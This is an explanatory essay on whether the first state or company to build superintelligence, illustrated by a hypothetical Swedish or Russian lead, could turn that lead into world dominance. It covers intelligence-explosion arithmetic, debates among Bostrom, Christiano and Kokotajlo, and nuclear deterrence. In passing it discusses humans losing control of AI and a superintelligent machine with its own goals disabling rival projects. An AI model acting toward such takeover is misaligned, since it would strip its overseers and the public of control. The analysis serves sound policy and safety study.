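# If Sweden or Russia built advanced AI first: the risk of concentrated power

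## The thought experiment and the questions inside it

Governments and companies in several countries are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at nearly all mental work. Some researchers and political leaders expect that whoever succeeds first will gain power over everyone else. They think a lead in AI would bring a lead in weapons and production, and that the leading country or company could then stop others from catching up. This worry about concentrated power is separate from the worry that people might lose control of AI systems, because it is about the harm that owners might do with systems that obey them.

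Suppose Sweden builds advanced AI first. Its government announces that a Swedish laboratory has a system better than the best human specialists at physics, finance, weapons design and programming, including the programming of AI, and that no other country has anything close. Nobody in Norway expects an invasion, but about ten million people now have something that eight billion others lack, and Norwegians and Brazilians cannot vote in Swedish elections.

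Now suppose that the same announcement comes from Moscow, with the same system and the same lead. Many readers will find this more alarming. They fear partly the winner's character and partly the lead itself, and the Swedish case helps to separate the two. If a Swedish victory still troubles readers who have nothing against the Swedish government, their worry is about the lead.

The pairing is an illustration and not a forecast. In rounded figures for the mid-2020s, the two countries compare as follows.

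| | Sweden | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Population | about 10.6 million | about 145 million |
| Share of world output, at market exchange rates | about 0.6% | about 2% |
| Nuclear weapons | none | more than 5,000 warheads, including retired ones |
| Alliances | NATO (since 2024); European Union | Collective Security Treaty Organization; defence treaty with North Korea (2024) |
| AI computing capacity | small next to the United States and China | small next to the United States and China; US export controls restrict its access to advanced chips |
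| Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, 2024 | about 9.4 out of 10 | about 2.0 out of 10 |

Sweden has little besides AI with which it could dominate other countries. If a Swedish lead would be enough to dominate the world, almost all of that power must come from the technology. Russia would add the technology to one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. The two countries also differ in size, weapons and allies, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of democracy versus autocracy.

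Neither Sweden nor Russia leads in AI. As of late 2026, the United States leads, through companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and China is its nearest rival. Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address* calls the two countries "AI superpowers". People disagree about how large the American lead is. President Donald Trump says the United States leads "by a lot", but he has an obvious interest in saying so. In an interview, European Center for Populism Studies' *Tom Davidson*, the researcher Tom Davidson warns that the United States may come to control the most powerful systems almost alone.

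Sweden and Russia both have ambitions in AI. The Swedish government published a national approach to AI in 2018, with the aim of leading the world in harnessing digital transformation. The *Decree of the President of the Russian Federation* (2019) approved a national AI strategy running to 2030 and ordered yearly progress reports to the president. Neither strategy has brought its country close to the frontier of AI development.

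### What political leaders have said

Many heads of state think AI will decide who rules. On 1 September 2017 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, told students that "whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world", according to the state-funded broadcaster RT, as quoted in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017). Meyer rightly objects to some outlets' reading of the remark as a plan for Russian conquest. Putin also called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly and promised that Russia would share its know-how with other nations, according to the Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'* (2017).

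It is unclear how much that promise is worth. Putin compared sharing AI to the way Russia shares its nuclear technology. Russia sells power reactors abroad but does not hand out the means to build warheads. A first builder (the state, company or coalition that first develops the technology) could likewise export the useful applications of AI and keep the decisive ones at home.

Putin was also speaking as the leader of a country that was behind. In his opening remarks the same day, recorded in the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), he told his young audience that other countries had larger populations and more advanced technology, and that Russia needed qualitatively new advances to keep its sovereignty. A state in that position fears that another country will lead in AI and rule as much as it hopes to do so itself. François Hollande, then president of France,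 had expressed a similar idea in March 2017, when he said that the nations that master AI "will be the powers of tomorrow", as Ifri's *Artificial Intelligence, The New Chess Piece Of Geopolitics* recalls.

Trump gave a shorter version of the claim on 13 September 2026, when a reporter in Doonbeg, Ireland, asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or accept regulation. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026), an Associated Press report, says he answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". The day before, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Trump was therefore using the claim to argue against slowing down. A fuller text of the same dispatch, AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI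 development* (2026), adds that he repeated the claim on the flight home. It also reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, called the loss of America's edge a potential "national security threat" but also asked for "some guardrails".

The line soon became a slogan. Trump posted "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" on social media on 21 September, according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*. A day later he told the United Nations General Assembly much the same, in a speech quoted in Republic World's *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’*. He also rejected international control of the technology as a "globalist scheme", and Revell (2026) centred his Fox Business report, *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech*, on that phrase.

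Trump did not explain in these remarks what the winner would gain. His administration had been more specific in March 2026, when Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the nation leading in AI would become the pre-eminent military power. National Herald's *Donald Trump touts AI lead, hits China and Europe on energy* reports that remark and Trump's own view that AI will decide both military and economic supremacy.

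Other leaders draw the opposite conclusion from the same premise. Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, said in July 2026 that no single country should dominate AI, and before the General Assembly met, leaders of more than twenty countries called for binding safety measures, as Gulf News reports. China and the United States did not sign. Opposing dominance is easy for China while it is in second place, as is calling for a win for the country in first.

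None of these statements is evidence that the winner would rule. Politicians say such things to raise budgets, resist regulation or encourage schoolchildren. The statements still matter because a government that believes the winner takes everything has reason to race and to fear a rival's success, even if that belief is false.

### The terms

Researchers use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. For example, an employer could use a single AGI system as a tax lawyer one week and a circuit designer the next, and it could do most other desk jobs too. A program that only plays chess is not AGI, however well it plays.

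Superintelligence goes well beyond that. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, defines it as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". For example, a system would qualify if it far outdid the best mathematicians at mathematics, the best generals at planning a campaign, the best engineers at designing an engine, and the best people in almost every other field. The definition sets no exact threshold, so people could disagree about whether a given system had crossed it. Trump added to the confusion by announcing at the United Nations that the American government would write "super intelligence" wherever it had written "artificial intelligence", which would stretch the word to cover an ordinary chatbot. The Swedish and Russian systems in the thought experiment are superintelligent in the paper's sense.

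An intelligence explosion is the rapid progress that occurs when AI improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next. For example, a system might take twelve months to design a better successor, which takes six months to design the next, which takes three, and so on. The total time, 12 + 6 + 3 + ..., never exceeds 24 months, however many generations follow. No real project could keep halving its time forever, because chips and electricity would run short, but a few such steps might be enough to turn a small lead into a large one.

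The other two terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other areas that is large enough for complete world domination. A state would have one if, for instance, its AI could disable every rival's missiles, submarines and command networks before anybody could order a launch, and could then keep them from being repaired. Having the strongest conventional forces is not enough, since the United States has them today and still cannot dictate terms to Russia or China.

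A singleton is a world order with one highest decision-making agency. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says it must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and to effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A democratic world republic with those powers would be one example.

The term "singleton" describes how power is arranged and leaves open who holds it. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world government, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine, as well as stranger cases such as a universal moral code that enforces itself. A Swedish victory could lead to any of the first three. Sweden might use its lead to found a world parliament elected by all adults. A Swedish faction might instead rule the world for its own benefit. Or the Swedes might hand so many decisions to their AI system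 that it became the highest authority. People within a singleton could still pursue very different goals, as Bostrom illustrates by comparing it to a liberal democratic state.

An actor with a decisive strategic advantage may or may not use it to create a singleton. Sweden, for example, could have the means to dominate the world but decline to use them, and other countries could catch up after a year.

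Bostrom does not treat a singleton as bad by definition. It could end arms races, which independent states find hard to do. In his opinion, life originating on Earth will more likely than not form one eventually. He bases this partly on the historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through city-states to nation states and international institutions, but that trend does not show when a singleton would form or what kind it would be.

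### Five claims

"Whoever wins AI wins" packs several claims into one sentence, and a person can accept some of them and reject others. The full worry needs all five of these:

1. The lead grows. A first builder that starts slightly ahead ends up far ahead.
2. The lead brings dominance, through military force, economic weight or both.
3. Other states fail to stop it, whether by catching up, by bargaining or by force.
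4. A few people hold the resulting power, and the public of the winning country does not.
5. The result is lasting and bad.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI has automated the main bottlenecks in AI research, the best AI also produces the fastest improvements, so the leader's advantage "can only grow" until it becomes decisive. The word "only" leaves no room for theft, copying from published work or a leader that sells its systems abroad, all of which have spread earlier technologies. The paper also expects a race between superpowers to end in one of three ways: one side wins a decisive strategic advantage, a major war breaks out, or humans lose control of their AI, which leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment. If humans lose control, it hardly matters whether the AI was built in Sweden or Russia, because nobody in either country gets what they wanted.

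António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the General Assembly in September 2026 that power was moving from governments to "a handful of private corporations and individuals", Mint reports. If he is right, "Sweden wins" may be the wrong description of the Swedish case. The winner could be the board of a Stockholm company, and the Swedish parliament might have little say in what it did next. In Russia, power would more likely go to the president and the people around him. In both cases, naming the country leaves open who can give the system orders.

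Bostrom writes that a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge, but nobody knows whether future technology will make that possible. The claim that a permanent singleton would be bad needs a further argument, since many people would defend a lasting world republic that kept the peace and treated people fairly. The winner's political character might be a reason to trust it, but only if that character doesn't change after it wins.

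The full worry depends on all five claims, so it is less likely than any one of them. For example, someone who gives the first claim an 80% chance, and each later claim an 80% chance if the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about a 33% chance (0.8⁵). A person can therefore find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

The parts of the chain deserve attention even if the whole is doubtful. A Russia with superior AI might overpower its smaller neighbours even if it failed to dominate China or the United States. A small group in Stockholm might use AI to take over the Swedish state without changing the balance of power between countries. Neither case ends in a singleton, but the people living under the result would still lose a great deal.

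## How a small lead in AI could become a large one

The idea that whoever wins AI wins everything depends on a small lead turning into a large one. Bostrom made the best-known case for this in the fifth chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarised the chapter for an online reading group and collected objections to it. The argument has four premises:

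1. A gap of months or years separates the leading project from the next one.
2. Progress may become very fast once AI does most of the work of improving AI.
3. The leader may then pass a critical threshold before the follower reaches it.
4. The leader may use its new abilities to keep rivals from catching up.

In an ordinary industry, a Swedish company six months ahead of a Russian one would sell a slightly better product for half a year. In AI, if Bostrom's premises hold, a Swedish laboratory with the same lead could have a superintelligent system by the end of those six months, while the Russian system was still no better than a good engineer.

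### The length of the gap

To estimate the usual gap, Bostrom compared the dates at which the United States and the Soviet Union acquired six military and space technologies. The Soviet Union tested a fission bomb 49 months after the United States, and the United States put a person into space one month after the Soviet Union. The longest gap, 60 months, was for missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. The other three gaps were 4, 4 and 36 months.

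In all six cases two superpowers were spending heavily, and building a bomb takes uranium or plutonium as well as knowledge. Ideas can spread faster than bombs, but secrecy can still delay their spread for years. Bostrom gives the example of public-key encryption, which now protects most internet traffic. British government cryptographers knew the main ideas by the early 1970s, and academic researchers found them independently in 1976 and 1978.

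A gap of several months between two AI projects would therefore be ordinary. The argument depends much more on what happens during those months.

### The speed of progress

Bostrom describes progress with a simple equation:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Bostrom uses "optimisation power" for the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving an AI system, and "recalcitrance" for how hard the system is to improve. At first, human engineers supply nearly all the effort. As the system gets better at programming and research, it supplies more, until it contributes more than its engineers and the rest of the world put together. Bostrom calls this point the crossover, after which an intelligence explosion can begin.

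In his worked example, human effort alone doubles the system's ability every 18 months, and the system becomes easier to improve as it gets better. After the crossover, the next doubling takes about 7.5 months, and within 18 months the system is a thousand times as capable.

Under the same formula, the leader's advantage in capability grows even if the follower always stays six months behind. At the leader's crossover, the leader is about 1.3 times as capable as the follower. By the time the leader reaches a thousand times its crossover level, the follower has reached only about four times that level, so the leader is roughly 260 times as capable.

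Bostrom offers these numbers only as an illustration, and the formula cannot hold for long, because it gives infinite ability at 18 months. In his second example, which does not depend on the formula, a project takes nine months to go from human level to the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence. A leader with a six-month head start has a superintelligence in month 12, but the follower does not reach the crossover until month 15. Bostrom thinks the leader could use those three months to disable the competing project for good.

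Grace points out a problem with the early part of this story. Before the crossover, most of a project's improvement comes from the outside world, which suggests that the outside world is improving about as fast. A Swedish laboratory that advances by reading American papers and buying American chips does not get ahead of America, and it has to do most of its own improving before the leap begins.

Whether any project will see such speed is uncertain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a detailed case that progress will be very fast, if not as fast as in Bostrom's most extreme scenarios. According to this paper, worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while three trends push AI forward much faster:

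- The computation that developers use in their largest training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010.
- Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by about a factor of three each year.
- Improvements after training, such as better use of tools, add roughly another factor of three, by an informal estimate from Anthropic.

Together these have the same effect as increasing training computation more than thirtyfold each year. If AI systems learn to do the work of researchers, research effort will start to grow roughly as fast as AI does. The paper concludes that a century's worth of technological progress would then probably take less than ten years.

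The writer Kevin Kelly disagrees. According to *Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's notes on the previous chapter, he thinks that faster thinking would not speed up progress very much, because slower processes would soon hold up research. For example, a superintelligent chemist could design a drug in an afternoon, but patients would still need months to show whether it worked. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts part of this and expects larger gains in mathematics and computer science than in drug development or particle physics. AI research lies somewhere between these extremes. It needs no patients, but it does need experiments, and large ones can occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

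### The arithmetic of a lead

A simpler formula is enough to show why speed matters. If capability doubles every *d* months and the follower is *L* months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2 to the power *L/d*. The exponent is the number of doublings that fit into the gap. For a gap of six months:

| Capability doubles every | Doublings in six months | Leader is ahead by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
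| year | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| four months | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| two weeks | 13 | about 8,000 |

At one doubling a year, Russia could offset Sweden's six-month lead by running 1.4 times as many copies of its own system. At one doubling every two weeks, Russia would need 8,000 times as many. This assumes that more copies can make up for weaker ones, which is generous to Russia, since a thousand mediocre mathematicians may never prove what one great mathematician can.

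The table leaves out two important things. One is that capability is not the same as power. "Capability" has no natural unit, so a factor of 8,000 could refer to speed, computation or the length of the tasks a system can finish, and these don't convert neatly into each other. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 100,000 to a million times as much effective training computation as its GPT-2, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips. GPT-2 wrote barely coherent text and GPT-4 could answer fluently on almost any subject, but OpenAI did not become 100,000 times as powerful. At the thirtyfold yearly rate, a six-month lead would come to about 5.5 times as much effective computation. Nobody knows how much influence that would bring, because influence also depends on armies, factories and allies.

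Grace adds that even an extremely capable AI gives nobody a decisive strategic advantage if many different people control its copies. For example, if a Stockholm company sells its system to Brazil, India and Norway, the copies may together do more than all of humanity without bringing Sweden any closer to ruling the world.

The other omission is that *L* can change. A Russian spy who copied the Swedish system could cut the gap from six months to a few days. A commenter in Grace's reading group asked why a rival with access to the leader's code could not just run it. Others replied that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach was worse, or that the code might not suit its computers. Either problem could cause a delay, but neither is a strong reason to expect a long one if the rival has a capable intelligence service.

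The gap can also grow. Bostrom compares the follower to a racing cyclist who rides in the shelter of those in front and loses it by falling too far back. A laboratory that falls too far behind may be unable to understand or use the leader's discoveries. The leader can slow its rivals further by sabotaging them. It may also keep secrets better than any human organisation, because an AI system has no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe.

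A leader might choose not to do any of this. The United States was the only nuclear power for about four years after 1945, and it did not use force to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Bostrom thinks a superintelligent machine with its own goals would hesitate less than a human government, but that concern is more about humans losing control of AI than about what Sweden or Russia would do with it.

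### The view that AI is like other technologies

New technologies rarely give a small group control of the world. They usually spread as others buy, copy, read about or steal them. The AI researcher Paul Christiano starts from this observation in a guest contribution to *Superintelligence 7*. He argues that a small group with better technology will still make slower progress than the rest of the world unless its advantage outweighs its small size. It will also want to sell or lease its technology, because a technology is worth more when more people use it.

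Christiano estimates that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. Even then, he adds in the discussion, its output would be only a modest fraction of the world's. He thinks such a jump is conceivable but unlikely. He agrees with Bostrom that very fast changes could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise. Without such changes, he sees little reason to treat AI as an exception.

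The economist Robin Hanson made a related objection on his blog, Overcoming Bias, shortly after Bostrom's book came out. He asked how one small project could become better at innovation than the rest of the world, which is already trying as hard as it can. In his view, intelligence is a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which needs its own well-made parts, so there is no single place where an inventor could improve them all at once. He compares a lone superintelligence project to a medieval blacksmith who hears that "industry" is coming and imagines forging an industry in his workshop.

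Later progress has weakened part of Hanson's case. He expected software to need perhaps centuries to rival human abilities, because programmers would have to improve thousands of separate parts. Developers have since found that training a large network on large amounts of data improves performance on many kinds of task at once. In 2019 the best language models could barely write a coherent paragraph, and by 2025 they outscored doctoral-level experts on a test of hard science questions.

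The rest of his objection has held up better. Large organisations with very expensive hardware made the progress, several of them at about the same time. Nothing so far resembles a tiny project that overtakes the world in a few weeks. But a larger project could also make its owner dangerous, and a national programme or a giant company would start much closer to the goal than Christiano's billion-dollar team.

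### Whether slower progress could also produce a winner

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a leader could win even if Christiano was right about the pace of change. He accepted for the sake of argument that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. A "soft takeoff" is this kind of continuous progress across many projects, with no sudden leap by any one of them.

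He then estimated that a country in the industrial age would have needed a lead of about thirty years to conquer everyone else. Germany in 1939, he suggested, could probably have beaten the entire world of around 1910. Using the Elo rating system from chess, he guessed that Germany would have had a lead of roughly 400 points, which corresponds to winning about 90% of the time. He also noted that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and that later designs made those ships obsolete in turn. For about two centuries, a handful of technologically advanced states divided up most of the world, and he thought they were held back mainly by one another.

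Kokotajlo says he is not a historian, and the comparisons are rough. A German army of 1939 that arrived in 1910 would soon have run short of fuel and spare parts, because the factories and refineries of 1910 could not have supplied it. Most of the examples also involve great powers, so they are weak evidence of what a thirty-year lead would do for a country as small as Sweden, and weaker evidence of what it would do for a single company.

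If a thirty-year lead was enough then, and progress in the age of AI runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between about four months and three years should be enough. Leads of that length are common in technology. Kokotajlo therefore put the chance at 30% or more that, even with a soft takeoff, one project would gain the ability to dominate the world, whether or not it used that ability.

In one model, the leading AI project can stay ahead of every rival without being more inventive than all of them combined. This answers the objection that no project can out-innovate everyone else. Each project in the model makes discoveries and decides whether to publish them or keep them secret. All projects can use what anyone publishes, but only the discoverer can use a secret. The leader therefore has all the world's public research plus its own secret discoveries.

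The leader would have to keep its secrets for a few years. Britain tried to stop its early industrial machinery from spreading and failed, but Kokotajlo argues that secrets leak much more from a whole economy than from one laboratory. Spies and disloyal employees would still work at roughly human speed while research sped up. A laboratory could also survive without selling its best work. DeepMind, the London AI company, was losing its parent company around a billion dollars a year when he wrote.

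One of his calculations does not fit his assumptions. He imagines that leaks and sales shrink a one-year lead to six months, and says that six months would by then equal 15 to 150 years of industrial-age progress. But at the speed he assumes, 10 to 100 times normal, six months equals 5 to 50 years. The lower end of that range is well short of the 30 years he thinks a conqueror needs.

### The mistake in the argument

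Kokotajlo later found a more serious problem himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), posted around January 2021, he wrote that his original argument was wrong. He had confused two measures of a lead: the number of secret ideas the leader has and the time a follower needs to catch up.

Suppose, for example, a Swedish laboratory has ten important secrets, and a Russian rival learns ten new ideas a year from published research. Russia needs a year to have as many ideas as Sweden has now, so Sweden is a year ahead. Then AI speeds up research everywhere, and Russia starts to learn a hundred new ideas a year. Sweden's ten secrets now give it a lead of only about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, it would need a hundred secrets.

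Kokotajlo compares AI projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. If every project keeps all its discoveries to itself, the distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second car is always three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars along. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks a great deal.

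The arithmetic in the table above has the same weakness. It holds the gap at six months while the doubling time falls from a year to two weeks. If progress speeds up because of discoveries that everybody shares, the gap shrinks too. Suppose the doubling time drops from 12 months to 1.2 and the gap drops from six months to 0.6. The gap is still half a doubling time, so the leader is still ahead by a factor of 1.4. Faster progress widens the lead when the leader produces much of that progress itself and keeps the results from others.

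Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of a few months to three years would be enough for a decisive strategic advantage during a soft takeoff, and that leads of this length are fairly common, but he was no longer confident that the leader could maintain one. Even so, he thought that doing about 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a single corporation that advantage.

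He also reported that Christiano agreed that a major world power could plausibly pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily. Christiano expected this to take less and less time as progress sped up, and his doubts were mainly about companies. Russia is closer to being a major world power than Sweden is, but a Swedish government that could tax a booming AI industry and put the money into a secret project would have an advantage that no company has.

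Even after the correction, it is uncertain whether the ability to dominate depends on the time needed to copy secret ideas or on the number of them. When a commenter on the review raised the second possibility, Kokotajlo answered that it might be right. If it is, a five-week lead could still be decisive, provided it contained the right ideas. For example, a method of breaking into every rival's computers might need only an afternoon. But the historical comparisons would then give less support, because they measure leads in years.

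### What the evidence in 2026 suggests

The strongest form of Bostrom's argument requires a loop in which better AI leads to more AI research, which leads to better AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this is happening yet. It represents AI progress as a diagram of causes and effects with several such loops. The result depends on elasticities, which measure the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%.

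In the model, whether progress accelerates by itself depends on the product of the elasticities around each feedback loop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that making AI 1% better raises research output by 0.5%, and that 1% more research output makes AI 0.8% better. The product is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a 1% improvement in AI leads to a further 0.4%, then 0.16%, then 0.064%. These extra gains shrink toward zero and total about 0.67%. If the product were above one, each gain would be larger than the last, and progress would keep accelerating without any outside push.

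Using existing data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loops are not currently strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be getting stronger. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, but it is the most direct evidence on Bostrom's second premise, and it counts against the idea that an intelligence explosion is already under way. It is much less reassuring about the next few years, because the loops could become strong enough in that time.

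They also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. An AI system might become excellent at the tests AI researchers use without becoming much better at other valuable work. A laboratory in Stockholm could then be far ahead in designing AI but only slightly ahead in medicine, engineering or military planning. The table of doublings would describe only the lead in designing AI.

A laboratory's report of how much of its research AI performs can be a poor guide to what matters, which is how much sooner its next, better system arrives. If programming takes up a quarter of the time in a research project and AI makes all of it instantaneous, the project still takes three-quarters as long as before, so it runs only about 1.33 times as fast. The laboratory could truthfully announce that AI writes all its code, yet a rival without that help would be only a little slower.

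The gap between developers is also hard to measure. Observers can count the months between the leader's release of a system and a competitor's release of one that matches it, but developers may have better systems than the ones they release. A first builder that followed Kokotajlo's strategy would stop publishing and keep its strongest system for internal research. The visible gap could then shrink while the real one grew, and other governments might not find out until the leader decided to use its strongest system.

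## Whether superior AI would bring military dominance

A large lead in AI could give a country any of three military advantages:

- a better army, which wins battles at a lower cost
- the power to coerce states that have no nuclear weapons
- the power to disarm a nuclear state without suffering retaliation

A better army does not always let a state impose its will, even on a much weaker country, though writers on AI often treat the two as the same. In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz notes that the United States failed to get the political results it wanted in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, although it was stronger than its opponents by every measure. A larger lead might have brought better results, however, and a state with no nuclear weapons and no powerful ally has few ways to resist a far stronger opponent.

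Nuclear states are much harder to coerce, because they can destroy an attacker's cities without first defeating its army. To do this after a nuclear attack, they only need some of their weapons to survive. Strategists call this ability to retaliate a second-strike capability.

The political scientist James Fearon argues that North Korea's nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, even though it has about 2% of China's population, 7% of America's, and a tiny economy compared with either. His chapter, "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He compares conflict between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher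 risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win the auction if it cares more about what is at stake.

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but Russia can respond to pressure on its vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear war. Horschig (2025), in *On The Horizon*, describes how Russia has also used nuclear signals to try to deter Western support for Ukraine. Western governments have continued to arm Ukraine, so nuclear weapons seem to protect a state's survival better than they advance its other aims.

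Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so a first builder that could conquer only countries without them would not have a decisive strategic advantage. To gain one, it would need a way to overcome the nuclear states' ability to retaliate.

### The case that a lead of months could be enough

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would bring military dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of view the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters expect the first builder of superintelligence to be able to neutralise its opponents easily, and they assume that the builder can keep the system under control.

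Aschenbrenner begins with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but an American-led coalition defeated it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology.

He then argues that billions of automated scientists and engineers could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's lead over Iraq. Robots would also automate factories, so the leader could produce weapons in numbers no rival could match.

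Aschenbrenner thinks the military advantage from superior AI would probably be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Better sensors could find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, new weapons could disable them, and a much larger missile defence could stop missiles fired by any that survived. The leading country could then destroy a rival's military power without taking heavy losses.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years would be enough for complete dominance, and that "mere months" might be enough if there is a rapid intelligence explosion. The Gulf War comparison does little to support the shorter figure, because six months would match the coalition's lead only if progress ran at about 50 times the normal pace. He relies instead on the possibility that AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it during those months. The new systems alone might then be enough for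 dominance, perhaps through hacking, before their owner had built many new weapons.

The Gulf War is also a better example of a superior army than of world domination. The coalition fought with equipment it had already built and trained with, against a country that had no nuclear weapons. The coalition did not go on to Baghdad, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years.

Aschenbrenner acknowledges that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical obstacles would slow progress, but he argues that a military a few decades ahead of its rivals would have a decisive advantage even without godlike inventions. This is reasonable for a war like the 1991 Gulf War, but much less certain for one in which the losing side could still destroy New York.

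### Why nuclear deterrence might survive superintelligence

Fearon's chapter is a reply to claims of this kind, and he means it to cover superintelligence as well as today's AI. He objects to discussions in which AI can do anything that the laws of physics allow, because people can then answer every proposed defence by imagining another AI capability. He suggests some limits on what AI could do. For example, even a superintelligence cannot know in advance which plan a general will pick by tossing a coin in private.

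A country could escape retaliation only with a strike that disarmed its enemy completely or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks neither is likely against a country that has arranged its forces well. An attacker would have to deal with submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks at almost the same time. The defender could make this harder by using decoys, moving its weapons, or finding ways to deliver them that a missile shield would not stop. It could do much of this without advanced AI.

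Submarines are a particular problem for the attacker because they hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Winter-Levy says they are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. He adds that the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines well at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, but never well enough for a disarming strike. This suggests that tracking can improve without making such a strike possible. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that combining all the necessary sensor data may be impossible for any computer. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far.

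The attacker would also have no way to test its plan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disarming strike takes 1,000 steps and each one works 99.9% of the time. If failures are independent, the whole plan has about a 37% chance of working (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). At 99.99% per step, the chance is about 90%. Nobody could tell which rate was right without a full rehearsal, and a rehearsal against another country's real forces would look like the start of a war. AI could run millions of simulations, but they would depend on what the attacker already knew about forces the defender was trying to hide.

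Turning a design into a working weapon also takes time. However good the design for a missile shield, people or robots would still have to build the factories, produce the parts and train the crews. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on AI and deterrence, notes that even the Trump administration's optimistic estimate for its planned missile shield, Golden Dome, is three years. A rival could use those years to build more warheads. The nuclear powers already respond to each other this way. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the United States, China and Russia are all upgrading their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence.

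Finally, a leader would have to order the attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who took part in the same 80,000 Hours interview, asks what a president would do if an AI system reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe that none of the targets was a decoy, and risk the destruction of American cities if that was wrong. Even a successful attack on the enemy's leaders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions for that case, and the Soviet Union built a system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, to retaliate if its leaders were killed.

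Strategists disagree about how completely a first strike would have to succeed to be useful. The most common view among academics is that destroying 90% of Russia's weapons would be useless, because the other 10% could still devastate the United States. American policy has long given more weight to limiting the damage, on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If leaders take the second view, AI might make them bolder in a crisis well before it could guarantee a completely successful strike, even if they never planned to strike first.

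Fearon accepts that AI could change war. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and he expects that the first country to make good military use of AI could likewise seize territory from non-nuclear states, or territory that a nuclear state did not care about enough to risk a nuclear war. He also accepts that AI that could control people's minds might defeat nuclear deterrence, since a leader under such control might never retaliate. Such a power would cause countries worse problems than the loss of their deterrent, but he considers it fanciful.

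### Whether the defender would have enough time

Fearon's reply depends on the defender having time to respond. According to Winter-Levy, whether it does depends on how fast the leader turns better AI into a military advantage and how fast its rivals adapt. If the leader is faster, there will be periods when a rival's deterrent is weak.

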